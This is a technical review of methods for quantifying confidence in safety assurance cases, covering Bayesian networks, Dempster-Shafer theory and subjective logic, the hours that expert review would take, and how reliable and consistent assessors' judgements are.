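When a claim needs two subclaims to both be true, assuming they are independent is usually slightly pessimistic, because claims with a shared cause tend to be true or false together. When either of two lines of support is enough, the same assumption can be dangerously optimistic. For example, if there is 5% doubt about the first line and 10% about the second, the doubt about the claim is 0.5% if they are independent, but 5% if the second fails whenever the first does.

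In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) no longer recommend the product or the sum of doubts for general use. They now choose a rule according to why there are several sub-claims. Their first example is the claim that a program contains no unreachable code, such as disabled debugging code that a fault might activate. An assessor has 95% confidence in the claim from testing and 90% from static analysis, which examines the code without running it. If the two methods are independent, the doubts multiply to 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005, which gives 99.5% confidence.

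Bloomfield and Rushby then multiply this 99.5% by 90%, their confidence in the side-claim that the methods are diverse and independent enough. The result is 89.5%, less than the 95% from testing alone, so the extra evidence appears to have reduced confidence. This happens because the multiplication gives the claim no support if the side-claim is false, even though testing would still support it. Including that support gives 0.9 × 0.995 + 0.1 × 0.95, or about 99%.

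Confidence in sub-claims about separate hazards can be combined as an average, weighted by each sub-claim's share of the risk. In one example, 60% of the risk comes from one hazard, 30% from another, and 10% from other cases, such as both hazards together. With confidence of 90%, 95% and 80% in the three sub-claims, the weighted average is 90.5%, while the product is 68%. The average suits a claim about the next hazardous situation, whichever it is. The product is a better guide for a claim that the system controls every hazard, because that claim needs all three sub-claims to be true.

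### Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network can represent a shared cause directly. The analyst draws an arrow from each cause to whatever it affects. The experts then give a probability for each item that has no incoming arrows. For every other item, they give a probability under each combination of its causes.

Suppose the sign case needs two claims, that the classifier meets its limit in clear weather and that it does so in fog. The same team labelled the images for both tests, and the panel gives a probability of 0.9 that the labels are reliable. If they are, the two claims have probabilities of 0.98 and 0.95. If they aren't, the probabilities are 0.5 and 0.4. Once the state of the labels is known, the panel considers the claims independent. The probability that both are true is

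0.9 × 0.98 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.4 ≈ 0.858

Without the network, an analyst would calculate an overall probability for each claim, 0.932 and 0.895, and multiply them to get 0.834. The shared cause makes little difference here.

It matters much more if the same numbers describe two tests of a single claim, either of which would be enough. The probability that both tests fail to support the claim is then

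0.9 × 0.02 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.6 ≈ 0.031

An analyst who assumed the tests were independent would get 0.007, less than a quarter of this figure. In a robustness case, a developer may present several tests as separate evidence even though they all use the same images.

A basic Bayesian network has no separate way to represent ignorance. It treats an answer of 0.5 the same way whether the expert knows nothing about the claim or has seen half of all similar claims fail. The analyst can at least test how much a guess matters by varying it. If the 0.4 for fog is varied from 0 to 1, the probability that both claims are true stays between 0.84 and 0.89.

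### Dempster-Shafer theory

Dempster-Shafer theory separates ignorance from disbelief. *A Model for Safety Case Confidence Assessment* (Guiochet, Do Hoang and Kaaniche, 2015) illustrates this with an indicator light. An observer assigns 0.2 to "on", 0.5 to "off" and 0.3 to "on or off". The evidence does not settle how to divide the 0.3 between the two states, so the probability that the light is on could be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.5.

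To apply the theory to a safety case, the experts state their confidence in each evidence item and in each link between an item and the claim. Suppose tests and formal verification each support the claim that a system is fit for use. If *g*(*B*) and *g*(*C*) are the confidence in the two items, and *p* and *q* the confidence in their links, then confidence in the claim is

*g*(*A*) = *p* *g*(*B*) + *q* *g*(*C*) − *p* *q* *g*(*B*) *g*(*C*)

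If we have complete confidence in the links, and confidence of 0.5 in the tests and 0.75 in the verification, the combined confidence is 0.5 + 0.75 − 0.375 = 0.875. Multiplying the doubts also leaves 0.125, but here that remainder represents ignorance about the claim rather than a probability that the claim is false.

Guiochet and colleagues set disbelief to zero throughout because they hold that nothing in a finished safety case should be false. A failed fog test would then contribute no confidence in the claim but could not count against it. Their version is therefore unsuitable for a panel still looking for defeaters, although Dempster-Shafer theory itself allows for disbelief.

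### Subjective logic and a traffic-sign classifier

Subjective logic has rules for calculating with experts' opinions. An opinion consists of belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which are numbers that add up to 1, and a base rate, which is the probability the expert would give the claim without any evidence. The expected probability is the belief plus the base rate times the uncertainty. With a base rate of 0.5, an expert who has no evidence and an expert who has strong evidence for even odds both have an expected probability of 0.5, but the first has an uncertainty of 1 and the second has an uncertainty close to 0.

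Analysts can derive an opinion from test results. With *r* successes and *s* failures, the usual formulas are

belief = *r*/(*r* + *s* + 2), disbelief = *s*/(*r* + *s* + 2), uncertainty = 2/(*r* + *s* + 2)

Herd, Zacchi and Burton (2024), in *A deductive approach to safety assurance*, applied this to a network that recognises construction signs so that a self-driving car on a motorway can return control to the driver. The network recognised 500 of 510 signs. They had no measurements to support the assumption that the camera and weather were within their specified limits, so they converted the verbal judgement "very likely true with high confidence" into numbers. They also assumed they knew nothing about whether the car would detect a breach of those limits and switch the function off.

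| Part of the argument | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty | Expected probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera and weather are within limits | 0.874 | 0.051 | 0.075 | 0.911 |
| Within the limits, the function recognises construction signs | 0.977 | 0.020 | 0.004 | 0.979 |
| Outside the limits, the car switches the function off | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Top claim: the function meets its safety requirement | 0.890 | 0.018 | 0.092 | 0.98 |

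The top claim had an expected value of 0.98, but the lower end of its 95% credible interval was 0.896. This gap is a sign that the argument depends partly on things nobody has measured.

The figure of 0.98 depends on the choice of base rate. By the ordinary rules of probability, the expected values of the three parts give 0.911 × 0.979 + 0.089 × 0.5, or about 0.94. The reported belief and uncertainty also give 0.94 with a base rate of 0.5. They give 0.98 only with a base rate of about 0.98, which in effect assumes that the function is almost as safe outside the limits as within them. Subjective logic represents ignorance explicitly, but the base rate still determines how ignorance affects the final number, so a reviewer should ask who chose the base rate and why.

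The example also treats a success rate as confidence in a claim. The requirement is that the function does not miss construction signs, but it missed ten in the test. The calculation would fit a claim that the network will recognise the next sign.

### Implausible results from published methods

In a study for NASA, *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Holloway (2016) examined twelve methods. Five used Bayesian networks, six used Dempster-Shafer theory or related approaches, and one used weighted averages. Graydon and Holloway first tried to reproduce each method's worked example to check that they understood the method, and succeeded for ten. They then changed the examples and looked for implausible results.

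They found such results for nine of the twelve methods. Two others, including the one by Guiochet and colleagues, had no worked example that they could reproduce. The last method's example was not suited to a fair test.

Some of the methods hid missing evidence or evidence against a claim. If ten sub-claims have equal weight, and nine have a confidence of 1 and the tenth has 0, their weighted average is 0.9, even if the tenth is that the brakes work. Other results depended on how broadly the analyst had defined each hazard. The product rule similarly gives 0.95 for a single hazard with 95% confidence, but 0.81 if the analyst splits that hazard into four and gives each 95%, although the system hasn't changed.

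There was little evidence in favour of the methods. Most papers offered one example with a plausible result. In the only experiment, Cyra and Górski asked 31 master's students to judge how strongly given premises supported a conclusion. The students' answers typically differed from the method's results by 0.66 to 1.10 steps on a five-point scale, about as much as a student's own answers differed when judging the same argument twice. However, Cyra and Górski had used the students' answers both to set the method's parameters and to test it. In a survey about another method, 13 of 21 safety experts agreed that it would make assessments more accurate and the other eight were neutral, but the experts had no data on its accuracy.

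Graydon and Holloway concluded that these methods need more validation before anyone recommends them as part of the basis for releasing a critical system. Their counterexamples show that a method can fail badly, but not how often this happens in practice or whether unaided experts would do better. Answering those questions would take controlled experiments or studies of past cases.

### Sound argument before numbers

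In their 2022 report, Bloomfield and Rushby write that all twelve methods can give implausible results, although Graydon and Holloway showed this for only nine. Bloomfield and Rushby suspect that the methods go wrong because they combine two tasks, checking whether an argument is sound and measuring confidence in it. Assurance 2.0 separates these tasks.

Reviewers first check that each claim follows from the claims and side-claims below it, and that the evidence is strong enough for the claims at the bottom. They then search for defeaters. They must refute each one, change the case or the system to deal with it, or accept it as a residual doubt after showing that the risk is negligible. Until they do, the affected claim and every claim above it count as unsupported. An analyst calculates probabilities only after these steps are complete.

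This prevents the failure in the brake example, because an unsupported claim about the brakes makes the top claim unsupported, however good the other nine sub-claims are. The method helps less against a defeater that nobody has thought of. If no reviewer asks whether the test images include dense fog, the sign case may pass the soundness check and also receive a high number.

In 2022, Bloomfield and Rushby had not yet tried their method on Graydon and Holloway's examples, but in 2025 they reported that the new rules are not susceptible to those examples. This answers the specific criticism, but it doesn't show that claims with a calculated confidence of 90% prove true nine times in ten. They still regard sound argument and the search for defeaters as the main tests, and suggest using the numbers to compare costs with gains in confidence or to find weak parts of a case. They also warn that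 relying on numbers can suppress judgement. Before the Challenger disaster, engineers had serious concerns about the space shuttle's seals in cold weather, but managers relied on numerical risk estimates that understated the danger.

### Three values instead of probabilities

*Propagating knowledge strength through assurance arguments using three-valued logic* (Hafver, McGeorge and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that labels each claim true, false or uncertain instead of giving it a probability. Experts may call a bottom-level claim true or false only if the knowledge behind it is strong, meaning that the evidence points consistently in one direction, its interpretation is uncontroversial, its source is trustworthy and the methods behind it are sound. If the knowledge is weaker, they may treat the claim as an assumption, provided that someone can enforce it or detect when it stops being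 true. Otherwise, the claim is uncertain.

If the justification for an inference step is true, the values of the sub-claims determine the value of the claim. If it is false or uncertain, the claim is uncertain, whatever the values of its sub-claims.

Hafver and colleagues demonstrate this on a machine learning tool that looks for cracks in photographs. The top claim is that the tool detects cracks as well as an expert who inspects the structure up close. In their example, there is strong evidence that the tool matches experts when both examine the same photographs. But experts might find more cracks on the structure itself than in photographs. Nobody has resolved this defeater, so the justification for relying on the photographs is uncertain, and so is the top claim.

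From this result, the developer can see that the next step is to compare experts' performance in the two settings. A probability of 0.8 for the top claim might have hidden that need. However, a trivial doubt can have the same effect as a serious one. In a case with 131 components, a single uncertain one could leave the whole case uncertain. Hafver and colleagues accept this drawback because they think nobody should accept an argument with unresolved uncertainty. They have not yet tested the method on real cases.

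### A rule for every link

Research on calculated confidence has continued. In *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments*, Herd, Kelly and colleagues (2026) assign a subjective-logic rule to every type of link in an assurance case. One rule applies when a claim needs all its sub-claims, and another when any one is enough. When several evidence items support the same claim, the analyst chooses a rule according to whether the items are independent. For each link, experts also give opinions on how probable the upper claim is if the lower one is true and if it is false. They must therefore judge every inference step explicitly, but the number of opinions they must supply grows with the size of the case.

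The researchers tested the rules on a small invented argument in which each link had a belief of 0.95 and an uncertainty of 0.05. With no information about the evidence, the top claim was completely uncertain. With full belief in every evidence item, belief in the top claim was 0.86 and uncertainty was 0.14, all from the links. With mixed evidence, belief was 0.74, disbelief 0.05 and uncertainty 0.21. These last figures show that doubt about the claim comes more from missing evidence than from evidence against it, which a single probability would not show.

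The example shows that an analyst can calculate confidence in the top claim from the evidence, but there was no real outcome to compare the results with. Herd and colleagues also concede that several of their rules require independent evidence, and that evidence is often not independent in practice because different measurements use the same data or model. For instance, if a car maker tested its classifier on the same photographs with and without artificial fog, the rule for independent evidence would reduce the uncertainty too much.

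## How long does it take to review a case?

To calculate confidence in the top claim, experts must give an answer for every evidence item and often several for every inference step. Graydon and Holloway complained that none of the papers they examined showed whether this would be feasible for a large case. *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases* (Diemert and Weber, 2026) has since estimated how many answers three of the methods require and how long an assessor would take to give them.

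### The size of published cases

Engineers measure the size of a case by the number of nodes, or boxes, in its diagram. Diemert and Weber collected node counts from six published cases, including one for a particle collider, one for pipeline inspections and one for a medical ventilator. The cases average 370 nodes, of which 144 are claims, 110 are evidence items and 99 are defeaters. The rest mark unresolved defeaters. The cases range from 261 to 503 nodes and from 54 to 165 evidence items. The argument for the traffic-sign classifier is a small fragment by comparison, with four evidence items.

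These counts leave out nodes that only give context or explain the structure. The collider case has 330 nodes by this count but 506 in total. At least five of the six cases come from publications by staff of Critical Systems Labs, a Canadian company that employs Diemert, so the average may partly reflect how one company writes its cases. It is unclear whether a case for a machine learning component would need more or less evidence than one for a ventilator.

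### Estimating the hours

Diemert and Weber model a case as a regular tree. The top claim has *n* sub-claims, each of those has *n* sub-claims of its own, and so on for *h* levels. Each claim at the lowest level rests on *m* evidence items. The time in minutes that one person needs to apply a method to the whole tree is

*T* = *t*ₚ × (*n*^*h* − 1) × [*αp* + (1 − *α*)*p*′] + *t*ᵥ × *m* × *n*^(*h* − 1) × [*αv* + (1 − *α*)*v*′]

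The first half of the formula covers the argument and the second half covers the evidence. The terms are:

- *n*^*h* − 1 is the number of claims. With 10 levels and an average of 1.72 sub-claims per claim, which roughly match the published cases, it comes to 226.
- *m* × *n*^(*h* − 1) is the number of evidence items. With one item for each of the lowest claims, it comes to 132. This includes unresolved defeaters, because the assessor has to judge those directly too.
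- *p* is the number of decisions the assessor makes to set up one inference step by hand, and *p*′ is the number when software fills in default values.
- *v* and *v*′ are the corresponding numbers for one evidence item.
- *α* is the share of steps and items that the assessor sets up by hand, here 0.2.
- *t*ₚ is the time for one decision about the argument, here 30 seconds, and *t*ᵥ is the time for one decision about an evidence item, here 5 minutes.

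For a Bayesian network, the assessor gives each sub-claim a weight, says whether the claim above needs all of them or only one, and states how much doubt would remain even if they were all true. With 1.72 sub-claims, that makes 3.72 decisions per step. If the software supplies the weights and the remaining doubt, there is only one decision left. The average is therefore 0.2 × 3.72 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.544 decisions per step. Each evidence item needs one decision, its probability. The total is

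*T* = 0.5 × 226 × 1.544 + 5 × 132 × 1 ≈ 174 + 660 = 834 minutes

or about 14 hours, of which the evidence takes 11.

Diemert and Weber made the same calculation for a Dempster-Shafer method and for their own method, Certus. Certus has nine verbal levels of belief, from "reject" to "certain", and the assessor chooses or writes a rule for combining them at each step. The totals below are theirs, and the split between argument and evidence follows from their formula.

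| Method | Decisions on the argument | Hours | Decisions on the evidence | Hours | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certus | 258 | 2.2 | 132 | 11 | 13 |
| Bayesian network | 348 | 2.9 | 132 | 11 | 14 |
| Dempster-Shafer | 471 | 3.9 | 264 | 22 | 26 |

The Dempster-Shafer method takes longer mainly because the assessor makes two decisions about each evidence item: how acceptable it is, and how sure the assessor is of that. The model allows five minutes for each decision. But an assessor who has just read a test report to make the first decision should need only a few seconds for the second. If the second decision took no time, the total would fall from 26 hours to about 15, close to the totals for the other two methods.

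Software defaults also save time. If the assessor had to set every value by hand, the Bayesian network would take 18 hours and the Dempster-Shafer method 34. The assumption that one step in five needs values set by hand has some support. In his doctoral thesis, *Confidence in Dynamic Assurance Cases* (2026), Diemert found that 21% of the reasoning steps he examined needed a custom rule in Certus. Nobody has checked whether the same share applies to the other two methods.

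The formula for the number of claims is exact only when every claim has two sub-claims. A tree with *n* sub-claims per claim has (*n*^*h* − 1)/(*n* − 1) claims, which is 313 rather than 226 when *n* is 1.72. This correction adds about an hour to the estimate for the Bayesian network. But 226 may be the better number for a typical case, because the published cases average 222 claims and resolved defeaters.

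### Where do the five minutes come from?

Diemert and Weber chose the 5 minutes and the 30 seconds by intuition, and they describe the resulting hours as rough illustrations. In the thesis, which contains an earlier version of the model, Diemert warns readers not to treat the hours as actual estimates of effort. The thesis gives 24 hours for Certus, but the formula gives 13, which is the figure in the later paper.

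Five minutes is meant as an average. Some checks, such as whether a manager approved a document, take seconds, while others require a long review and conversations with several people. A few difficult items can therefore take up most of the total time. If 120 of the 132 items take five minutes each and the other 12 take an eight-hour day, the average rises to 48 minutes.

The model may also assume that the assessor already knows the evidence, since it is meant to estimate the work that a confidence method adds to ordinary case preparation. An engineer who wrote the test report might well choose a probability for it in five minutes, but an outside expert would first have to read the report and the records behind it. The checklist for a single test report on the sign classifier had eleven questions, and answering one of them required a second team to relabel the images.

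If an expert instead needs an average of one hour per evidence item, and everything else in the Bayesian estimate stays the same, the evidence takes 132 hours and the argument still takes 3. That is about 135 hours per expert, or more than three working weeks. A panel of six needs about 810 hours if everyone examines everything. The one-hour figure is no better supported than the five minutes, but the comparison shows how strongly the result depends on a number that nobody has measured. Doubling the time for each decision about the argument would add only 3 hours per expert.

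Neither estimate includes time for the training, calibration questions, discussion or second round of answers that are part of a structured elicitation. They include time to deal with defeaters already in the case, but not to look for new ones.

### Comparison with elicitation workshops

Past elicitations give some idea of how many questions a panel can answer in a given time. In the Australian defence study, each two-day workshop covered 17 questions of interest and 15 calibration questions, which the experts had already answered once. Hemming and colleagues considered 32 questions enough for their purposes without tiring the experts. At 17 questions of interest per workshop, 132 evidence items would need about eight workshops, or 16 days. At eight hours a day, that is 128 hours per expert, close to the 135 hours above. However, the panel would have to answer the calibration questions only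 once, so if it could handle 32 questions at every workshop, it would need five workshops.

Panels can also work much faster. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) describes a two-hour online workshop on the risk that criminals use language models to create malware. For each of five cybersecurity tasks, the experts estimated the probability that a malicious actor would succeed with help from a model that could solve that task but nothing harder. The organisers believed that groups of more than five people do not make full use of everyone's opinion, so they split the experts into two groups that worked through the same tasks.

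The experts had less than 24 minutes per task on average, because the two hours also included an introduction and a warm-up discussion. At 24 minutes per item, 132 items would take about 53 hours. The experts in this workshop had little to read, since the main input for each task was a short description. They did not have to check test logs or camera settings before answering.

SHELF, in which the group has to agree on a probability distribution, is slower. In slides for a keynote talk on structured expert judgement, Bedford says a one- or two-day workshop produces two to five distributions. Even at five a day, 132 items would take more than five working weeks. This estimate is probably too high for items that need only a yes-or-no judgement, because a distribution for an unknown quantity takes more work than a single probability.

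The table shows what different averages would mean for the whole case, using the Bayesian network estimate of 3 hours for the argument.

| Average time per evidence item | One expert | Six experts, to the nearest 10 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 14 hours | 80 hours |
| 24 minutes | 56 hours | 330 hours |
| 1 hour | 135 hours | 810 hours |
| 4 hours | 531 hours | 3,190 hours |

A reviewer could easily spend four hours on one item if it required comparing a set of test images with weather records. Few developers would pay for 3,190 hours of expert time on one case, so a panel working at that rate could not examine everything.

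### What practitioners say about the extra work

For *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024) interviewed 19 practitioners recruited from their own professional networks. The participants had an average of 16 years of experience in assurance and came from industries such as cars, aviation and defence. Thirteen took a negative view of quantified confidence, and the interviews also covered why people avoid confidence methods.

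Thirteen of the 19 participants named extra work as a barrier. Even the one supporter of quantified confidence expected project managers to resist: "You're asking me basically to delay the project by looking at these confidence levels". Another said that reviewing every step of a large argument becomes labour-intensive even without quantifying confidence. All 19 had used some form of review, but only five described checking at each reasoning step whether the sub-claims supported the claim above.

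Nine participants raised the problem of subjectivity, that two assessors can review the same case and reach different results. One asked whose numbers to trust when two people's were totally different. A panel that scores and combines its members' answers can respond to this problem, but it multiplies the work. Six experts would need more than 80 hours in total, even at the optimistic estimate of 14 hours each.

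Only two of the 19 participants had used a quantitative method on a real system, and the interviewers let participants name barriers to methods they had never tried. The complaint that quantitative methods add extra work is therefore mostly a prediction. It is plausible, given how many numbers these methods require, but it does not show how long the work takes.

Seventeen participants said assessing confidence had helped their past projects, and 16 thought it should be mandatory or recommended. But only six had used the results to support a decision to deploy a system. A manager has little reason to pay for several more weeks of expert time if the result will not affect that decision.

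The search for defeaters also has no clear end. Twelve participants had used defeaters, and most of those who discussed using them found it valuable. One said that the first attempt had revealed about 25 problems that earlier safety cases for the same product had missed. However, participants complained that there is no rule for when to stop looking. An organiser can estimate how long it will take to judge 132 known items, but the time to search for unknown problems depends on how much the developer is willing to spend.

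### Measured review time

Companies rarely publish their assurance cases, which often contain confidential information, and records of the time spent on them are even rarer. The best record is for the collider case, one of the six above. Viger, Joyce and colleagues wrote this case in *Assessing the Usefulness of Assurance Cases* for the system that has to detect an unstable particle beam in the Large Hadron Collider at CERN, the European physics laboratory, and safely remove it before it damages the machine.

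Four people wrote the case over about three months, using public documents. The project took 91.9 workdays, including the time to study the system:

| Engineer | Work | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Junior, full time | Writing the case | 28.0 |
| Junior, full time | Writing the case | 28.0 |
| Senior, full time | Writing the case | 31.4 |
| Senior, part time | Review, verification and validation | 4.5 |

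At eight hours a day, the 4.5 days come to 36 hours. That would be about half an hour for each of the 70 evidence items, although the reviewer must also have spent time on the rest of the argument. Applying a Bayesian network to a case of this size would take about 10 hours under Diemert and Weber's model. The two figures cover different work, because the 36 hours went on ordinary review, which didn't require anyone to give probabilities.

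The true review time was probably longer than 4.5 days. Viger and colleagues report that five additional engineers checked the case for consistency and quality over two weeks, but the record has no separate entry for them. Five people working full time for two weeks would have spent 50 days between them. Either they spent less than a day each on the review, or most of their time is missing from the total.

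The writers also reviewed each other's work during the seven weeks of writing, in two-hour sessions held twice a week to go through the argument and find links between its branches. If all four attended every session, this took 112 person-hours, about three times the 36 hours booked as review. Elsewhere the paper describes the meetings as weekly, which would halve that figure. Either way, much of the checking took place before the formal review began.

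Three senior CERN experts then reviewed the finished case. They could edit it directly in the software, and they received a list of its 105 defeaters, sorted by how well the public documents dealt with each one. They had years of knowledge about the system and could point to documents the writers had not found. They made 20 comments, and their answers led the writers to reclassify 27 defeaters. Viger and colleagues do not report how many hours the review took. That figure would be a poor guide for an outside panel anyway, because the panel would have to learn how the system works before it could judge the evidence.

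Viger and colleagues call the cost of the case negligible beside the roughly 200 million dollars and ten years spent building the system. That comparison is less reassuring for a small software component that its developers retrain every few months. The cost also includes writing and ordinary review, but not a panel. At one hour per evidence item, a six-person panel would need 810 hours, or about 101 workdays, to review an average case, which is more than the whole collider assurance case project took.

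For a machine learning component, the closest example is a safety case for SMIRK, an experimental system that brakes a car automatically when a pedestrian is in its path. Borg and colleagues built it in a two-year project and tested it only in simulation (*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, 2022). They followed AMLAS, the York method behind the traffic-sign argument, which calls for 34 documents and other items in a complete case.

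The project team held two formal inspections, one of the software requirements and one of the data specification. For each inspection, the lead authors explained the document, handed out a checklist and assigned each reviewer a perspective that suited their expertise. The reviewers then read the document separately and noted problems. Two weeks after starting, they met online, went through the entire document and compared their findings. The authors corrected the document, and the reviewers who had found each problem checked the correction.

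Because the reviewers had first worked separately, Borg and colleagues could use the overlap between the reviewers' findings to estimate how much work remained. The method, called capture-recapture, comes from counting wild animals. Suppose one reviewer finds 10 faults and another finds 8, with 4 faults on both lists. The second reviewer has found 40% of the faults the first one found. If the second reviewer's 8 faults are also 40% of all the faults, there are about 20 in total. The two reviewers have found 14 different faults, so about 6 remain. The estimate will be too low if some faults are hard for everyone to see.

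The account of the inspections does not give the number of reviewers or the hours they spent. The two weeks ran from the start of reading to the meeting, and a reviewer might have spent one afternoon or several days of that time on the review. All the reviewers worked in automotive research and development at the same organisations as the paper's authors, so they were not independent assessors.

The inspections also covered only the two specifications. The journal's peer reviewers received the complete safety case as part of the paper, but there is no record of how long they spent on it either. They had unusually good access, since the team published the software, the trained model and the 185 gigabytes of labelled images. An assessor of a commercial system would normally have to negotiate for each of these.

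## Does a heavier workload make the judgements less reliable?

At an hour per evidence item, one expert would need more than three working weeks to review an average case. Organisers who cannot pay for that may give experts less time for each item, ask them to work longer days or give them only part of the evidence. The effect on the reliability of their answers depends partly on how "reliable" is defined.

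### Calibration, agreement and consistency

Calibration is how closely an expert's stated probabilities match what turns out to be true. Agreement is how close two experts' answers are when they have the same evidence. Consistency is how close one expert's answers are when that expert judges the same evidence twice. A camera engineer who gives the sign claim a probability of 0.9 in March and 0.6 in April, with no new evidence, is inconsistent whether or not the claim is true.

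An analyst can measure agreement and consistency without knowing whether the claim is true. To measure agreement, the analyst gives two experts the same evidence pack. To measure consistency, the analyst asks one expert to judge the same pack twice, with a long enough gap for the expert to forget the first answer. Calibration can only be measured against known outcomes, so if the classifier's true failure rate stays unknown, the analyst has to use calibration questions and assume that experts who do well on them also judge the real claim well.

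Agreement between experts and consistency over time are easier to measure than calibration, but they can mislead. Six hurried experts who all take their answer from the developer's summary will agree perfectly and would probably give the same answer next month, whereas six careful experts who each found a different problem would agree less. A heavier workload could therefore improve agreement and consistency while making calibration worse.

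Little is known about how consistent practising assessors are when they judge the same assurance case twice.

### How much do assessors disagree?

Any effect of workload adds to the ordinary disagreement between assessors. Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2026), in *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, give the most direct figures on this disagreement. A language model wrote 171 possible defeaters for two real assurance cases, one for a car's adaptive cruise control and one for the protection system of the Large Hadron Collider. Two safety experts scored each defeater from 0 to 2 on how well it stated the flaw, its location in the case and why it mattered.

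On the "why" of the cruise-control defeaters, the experts gave the same mark to 42 out of 75, or 56%. But the first expert had given the top mark to 55 of them and the second to 50. If they had handed out those marks at random, they would still have agreed on about 57%. A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

*κ* = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.56 − 0.57) / (1 − 0.57) ≈ −0.02

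A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Across both cases and all three marks, kappa ranged from −0.02 to 0.44. It was lowest for "why" and highest for "where" in both cases.

Kappa somewhat overstates the disagreement, because when two people give most items the top mark, a few differences are enough to reduce it to zero. Even so, the experts gave different "why" marks to roughly four in ten defeaters. They were marking how well a sentence made its point, which is easier than judging how likely a claim is to be true.

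Agreement was better in *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026), where two assessors scored the strength of security controls from 0 to 3. They gave the same score in 18 of 30 cases and were within one level of each other in 29. Two weighted versions of kappa, which treat a near miss as partial agreement, were 0.58 and 0.73. Most disagreements were about controls that the documentation described but no separate record confirmed, such as a vulnerability scan that the software's build process did not enforce. Two reviewers of the sign case could differ in the same way if one accepted the car maker's statement that the testers were independent and the other asked for the access records.

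Auditors of machine learning systems also lack a shared standard for accepting an assurance case. Adler and Klaes (2022), in *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems*, summarise discussions from ExamAI, a German project on testing and auditing AI, with people from industry, accident insurers and standards bodies. Ideally, different auditors would reach the same result on the same case, but no objective criteria for acceptance emerged from the discussions, and an existing framework covers only how to assess a case. Adler and Klaes add that people with a strong background in both safety and data science are extremely rare, so a few specialists may end up with much of the work. The project is evidence that practitioners worry about inconsistent audits, but it did not measure how often auditors agree.

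Some practitioners doubt ordinary review for similar reasons. Diemert and colleagues interviewed 19 practitioners, one of whom thought an open discussion between several reviewers and the authors was the best way to gain confidence. Another said people put "probably more store than I'm comfortable with" on peer review.

*Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) compares an expert ranking of security risks in language-model applications with a ranking based on recorded incidents. Prompt injection, in which an attacker slips instructions into the text a model reads, ranked first among the experts but 12th in the incident data, with a plausible range from 4th to 18th. For the 17 risks that could be measured from the incident data, the weighted kappa between the two rankings was 0.20, with a 90% interval from −0.16 to 0.57. Incident records are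 an imperfect check because they leave out attacks nobody noticed or reported, but the comparison still shows why an organiser should not treat agreement within a panel as proof that the panel is right.

### Reading faster

Experts who are short of time may skim. The best evidence on the effect of reading speed comes from software inspection, in which a team reads a document or code to find defects. Shull and Seaman (2008), in *Interim Report on Heuristics about Inspection Parameters*, collected records of 2,529 inspections from 81 NASA projects. They checked whether teams that followed NASA's guidelines on pages covered per hour and meeting length found more defects.

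| Guideline | Period | Average defects found when teams followed it | Average when they did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended pages per hour | Up to 1994 | 15.6 (115 inspections) | 7.4 (355 inspections) |
| Recommended pages per hour | From 1995 | 4.4 (23 inspections) | 4.1 (134 inspections) |
| Meeting under two hours | All years | 7.1 (644 inspections) | 23.6 (36 inspections) |

In the older records, teams that kept to the recommended speed found about twice as many defects, but in the newer ones there was hardly any difference. Shull and Seaman's first analysis found a benefit in the newer records too, but it disappeared after they corrected the meeting lengths, which some NASA centres had reported as person-hours. Only 23 of the newer inspections were at the recommended speed, so the analysis could have missed a real benefit.

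Nobody assigned the teams to a speed at random. Teams may have slowed down because they expected a document to be full of defects, or because they had found many and needed time to discuss them. Shull and Seaman call their results preliminary. They also found that teams at the recommended speed found more defects per page but fewer per hour of work. A panel that reads more slowly may likewise find more problems, but each one will take longer to find.

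In a vendor's study of code review, reviewers who read more than 450 lines of code an hour found fewer defects per line than average in 87% of cases, according to a blog post by Conley. An article on the same study, CM Crossroads' *largest case study code reviews ever*, recommends giving a reviewer about 200 lines at a time and never more than 400. These figures have the same weakness as NASA's, since a reviewer who finds nothing finishes sooner. However, research on developers who review their own work has found a link between speed and missed defects even after allowing for differences in ability, so speed probably does have some effect.

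Parts of an assurance review closely resemble software inspection. A reviewer who compares the version numbers in a test report, or searches a log for a failed run, looks for errors that are easy to miss when reading quickly but easy to confirm once found. The comparison is weaker for a camera engineer judging whether artificial fog resembles real fog, because extra reading time may not help if nobody has taken photographs in real fog. Defect counts also do not measure calibration, because they do not show whether the inspectors knew how much they had missed.

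Forecasting tournaments come closer, because people give probabilities and the organisers learn the outcomes. But forecasters usually choose how long to spend on a question. If those who spend the most time are the most accurate, they may simply be the most motivated or the best informed.

### Relying on a summary or a sample

An expert who cannot read everything may turn to the developer's summary instead. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) describes how hard it is to review the case itself. Reviewers may have to carry out "industrial archaeology" to uncover the arguments and evidence, and the people who wrote the case may assume that reviewers know the system as well as the developers do.

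Reading the summary first may also encourage confirmation bias. According to research discussed in *The role of actively open minded thinking* (2013), having a tentative answer biases people's search for new information. An expert who has read that the classifier is 99.9% accurate might see three foggy images in the test set and conclude that the testers had covered fog. It isn't known how often reviewers of assurance cases rely on summaries, or how much worse their judgements are when they do.

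Another shortcut is to check only some of the evidence items. In nuclear power, assessors of digital control systems often lack the resources for a complete assessment and need a strategy for limiting it. Suppose that 5 of the 132 evidence items in an average case have serious flaws, and an expert checks 33 items chosen at random. The chance that the expert misses all five is

(99/132) × (98/131) × (97/130) × (96/129) × (95/128) ≈ 0.23

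If all 33 items turn out to be sound, the expert can be 95% confident that fewer than 10 of the 132 are flawed. That may be good enough for a set of image labels, where a few errors change the result only slightly, but it gives little assurance in an argument that needs every item to be sound.

Experts who check only a sample can still be well calibrated if they lower their probability to allow for what they have not read. The risk is that they give the same 0.95 after reading 33 items as they would have given after reading 132.

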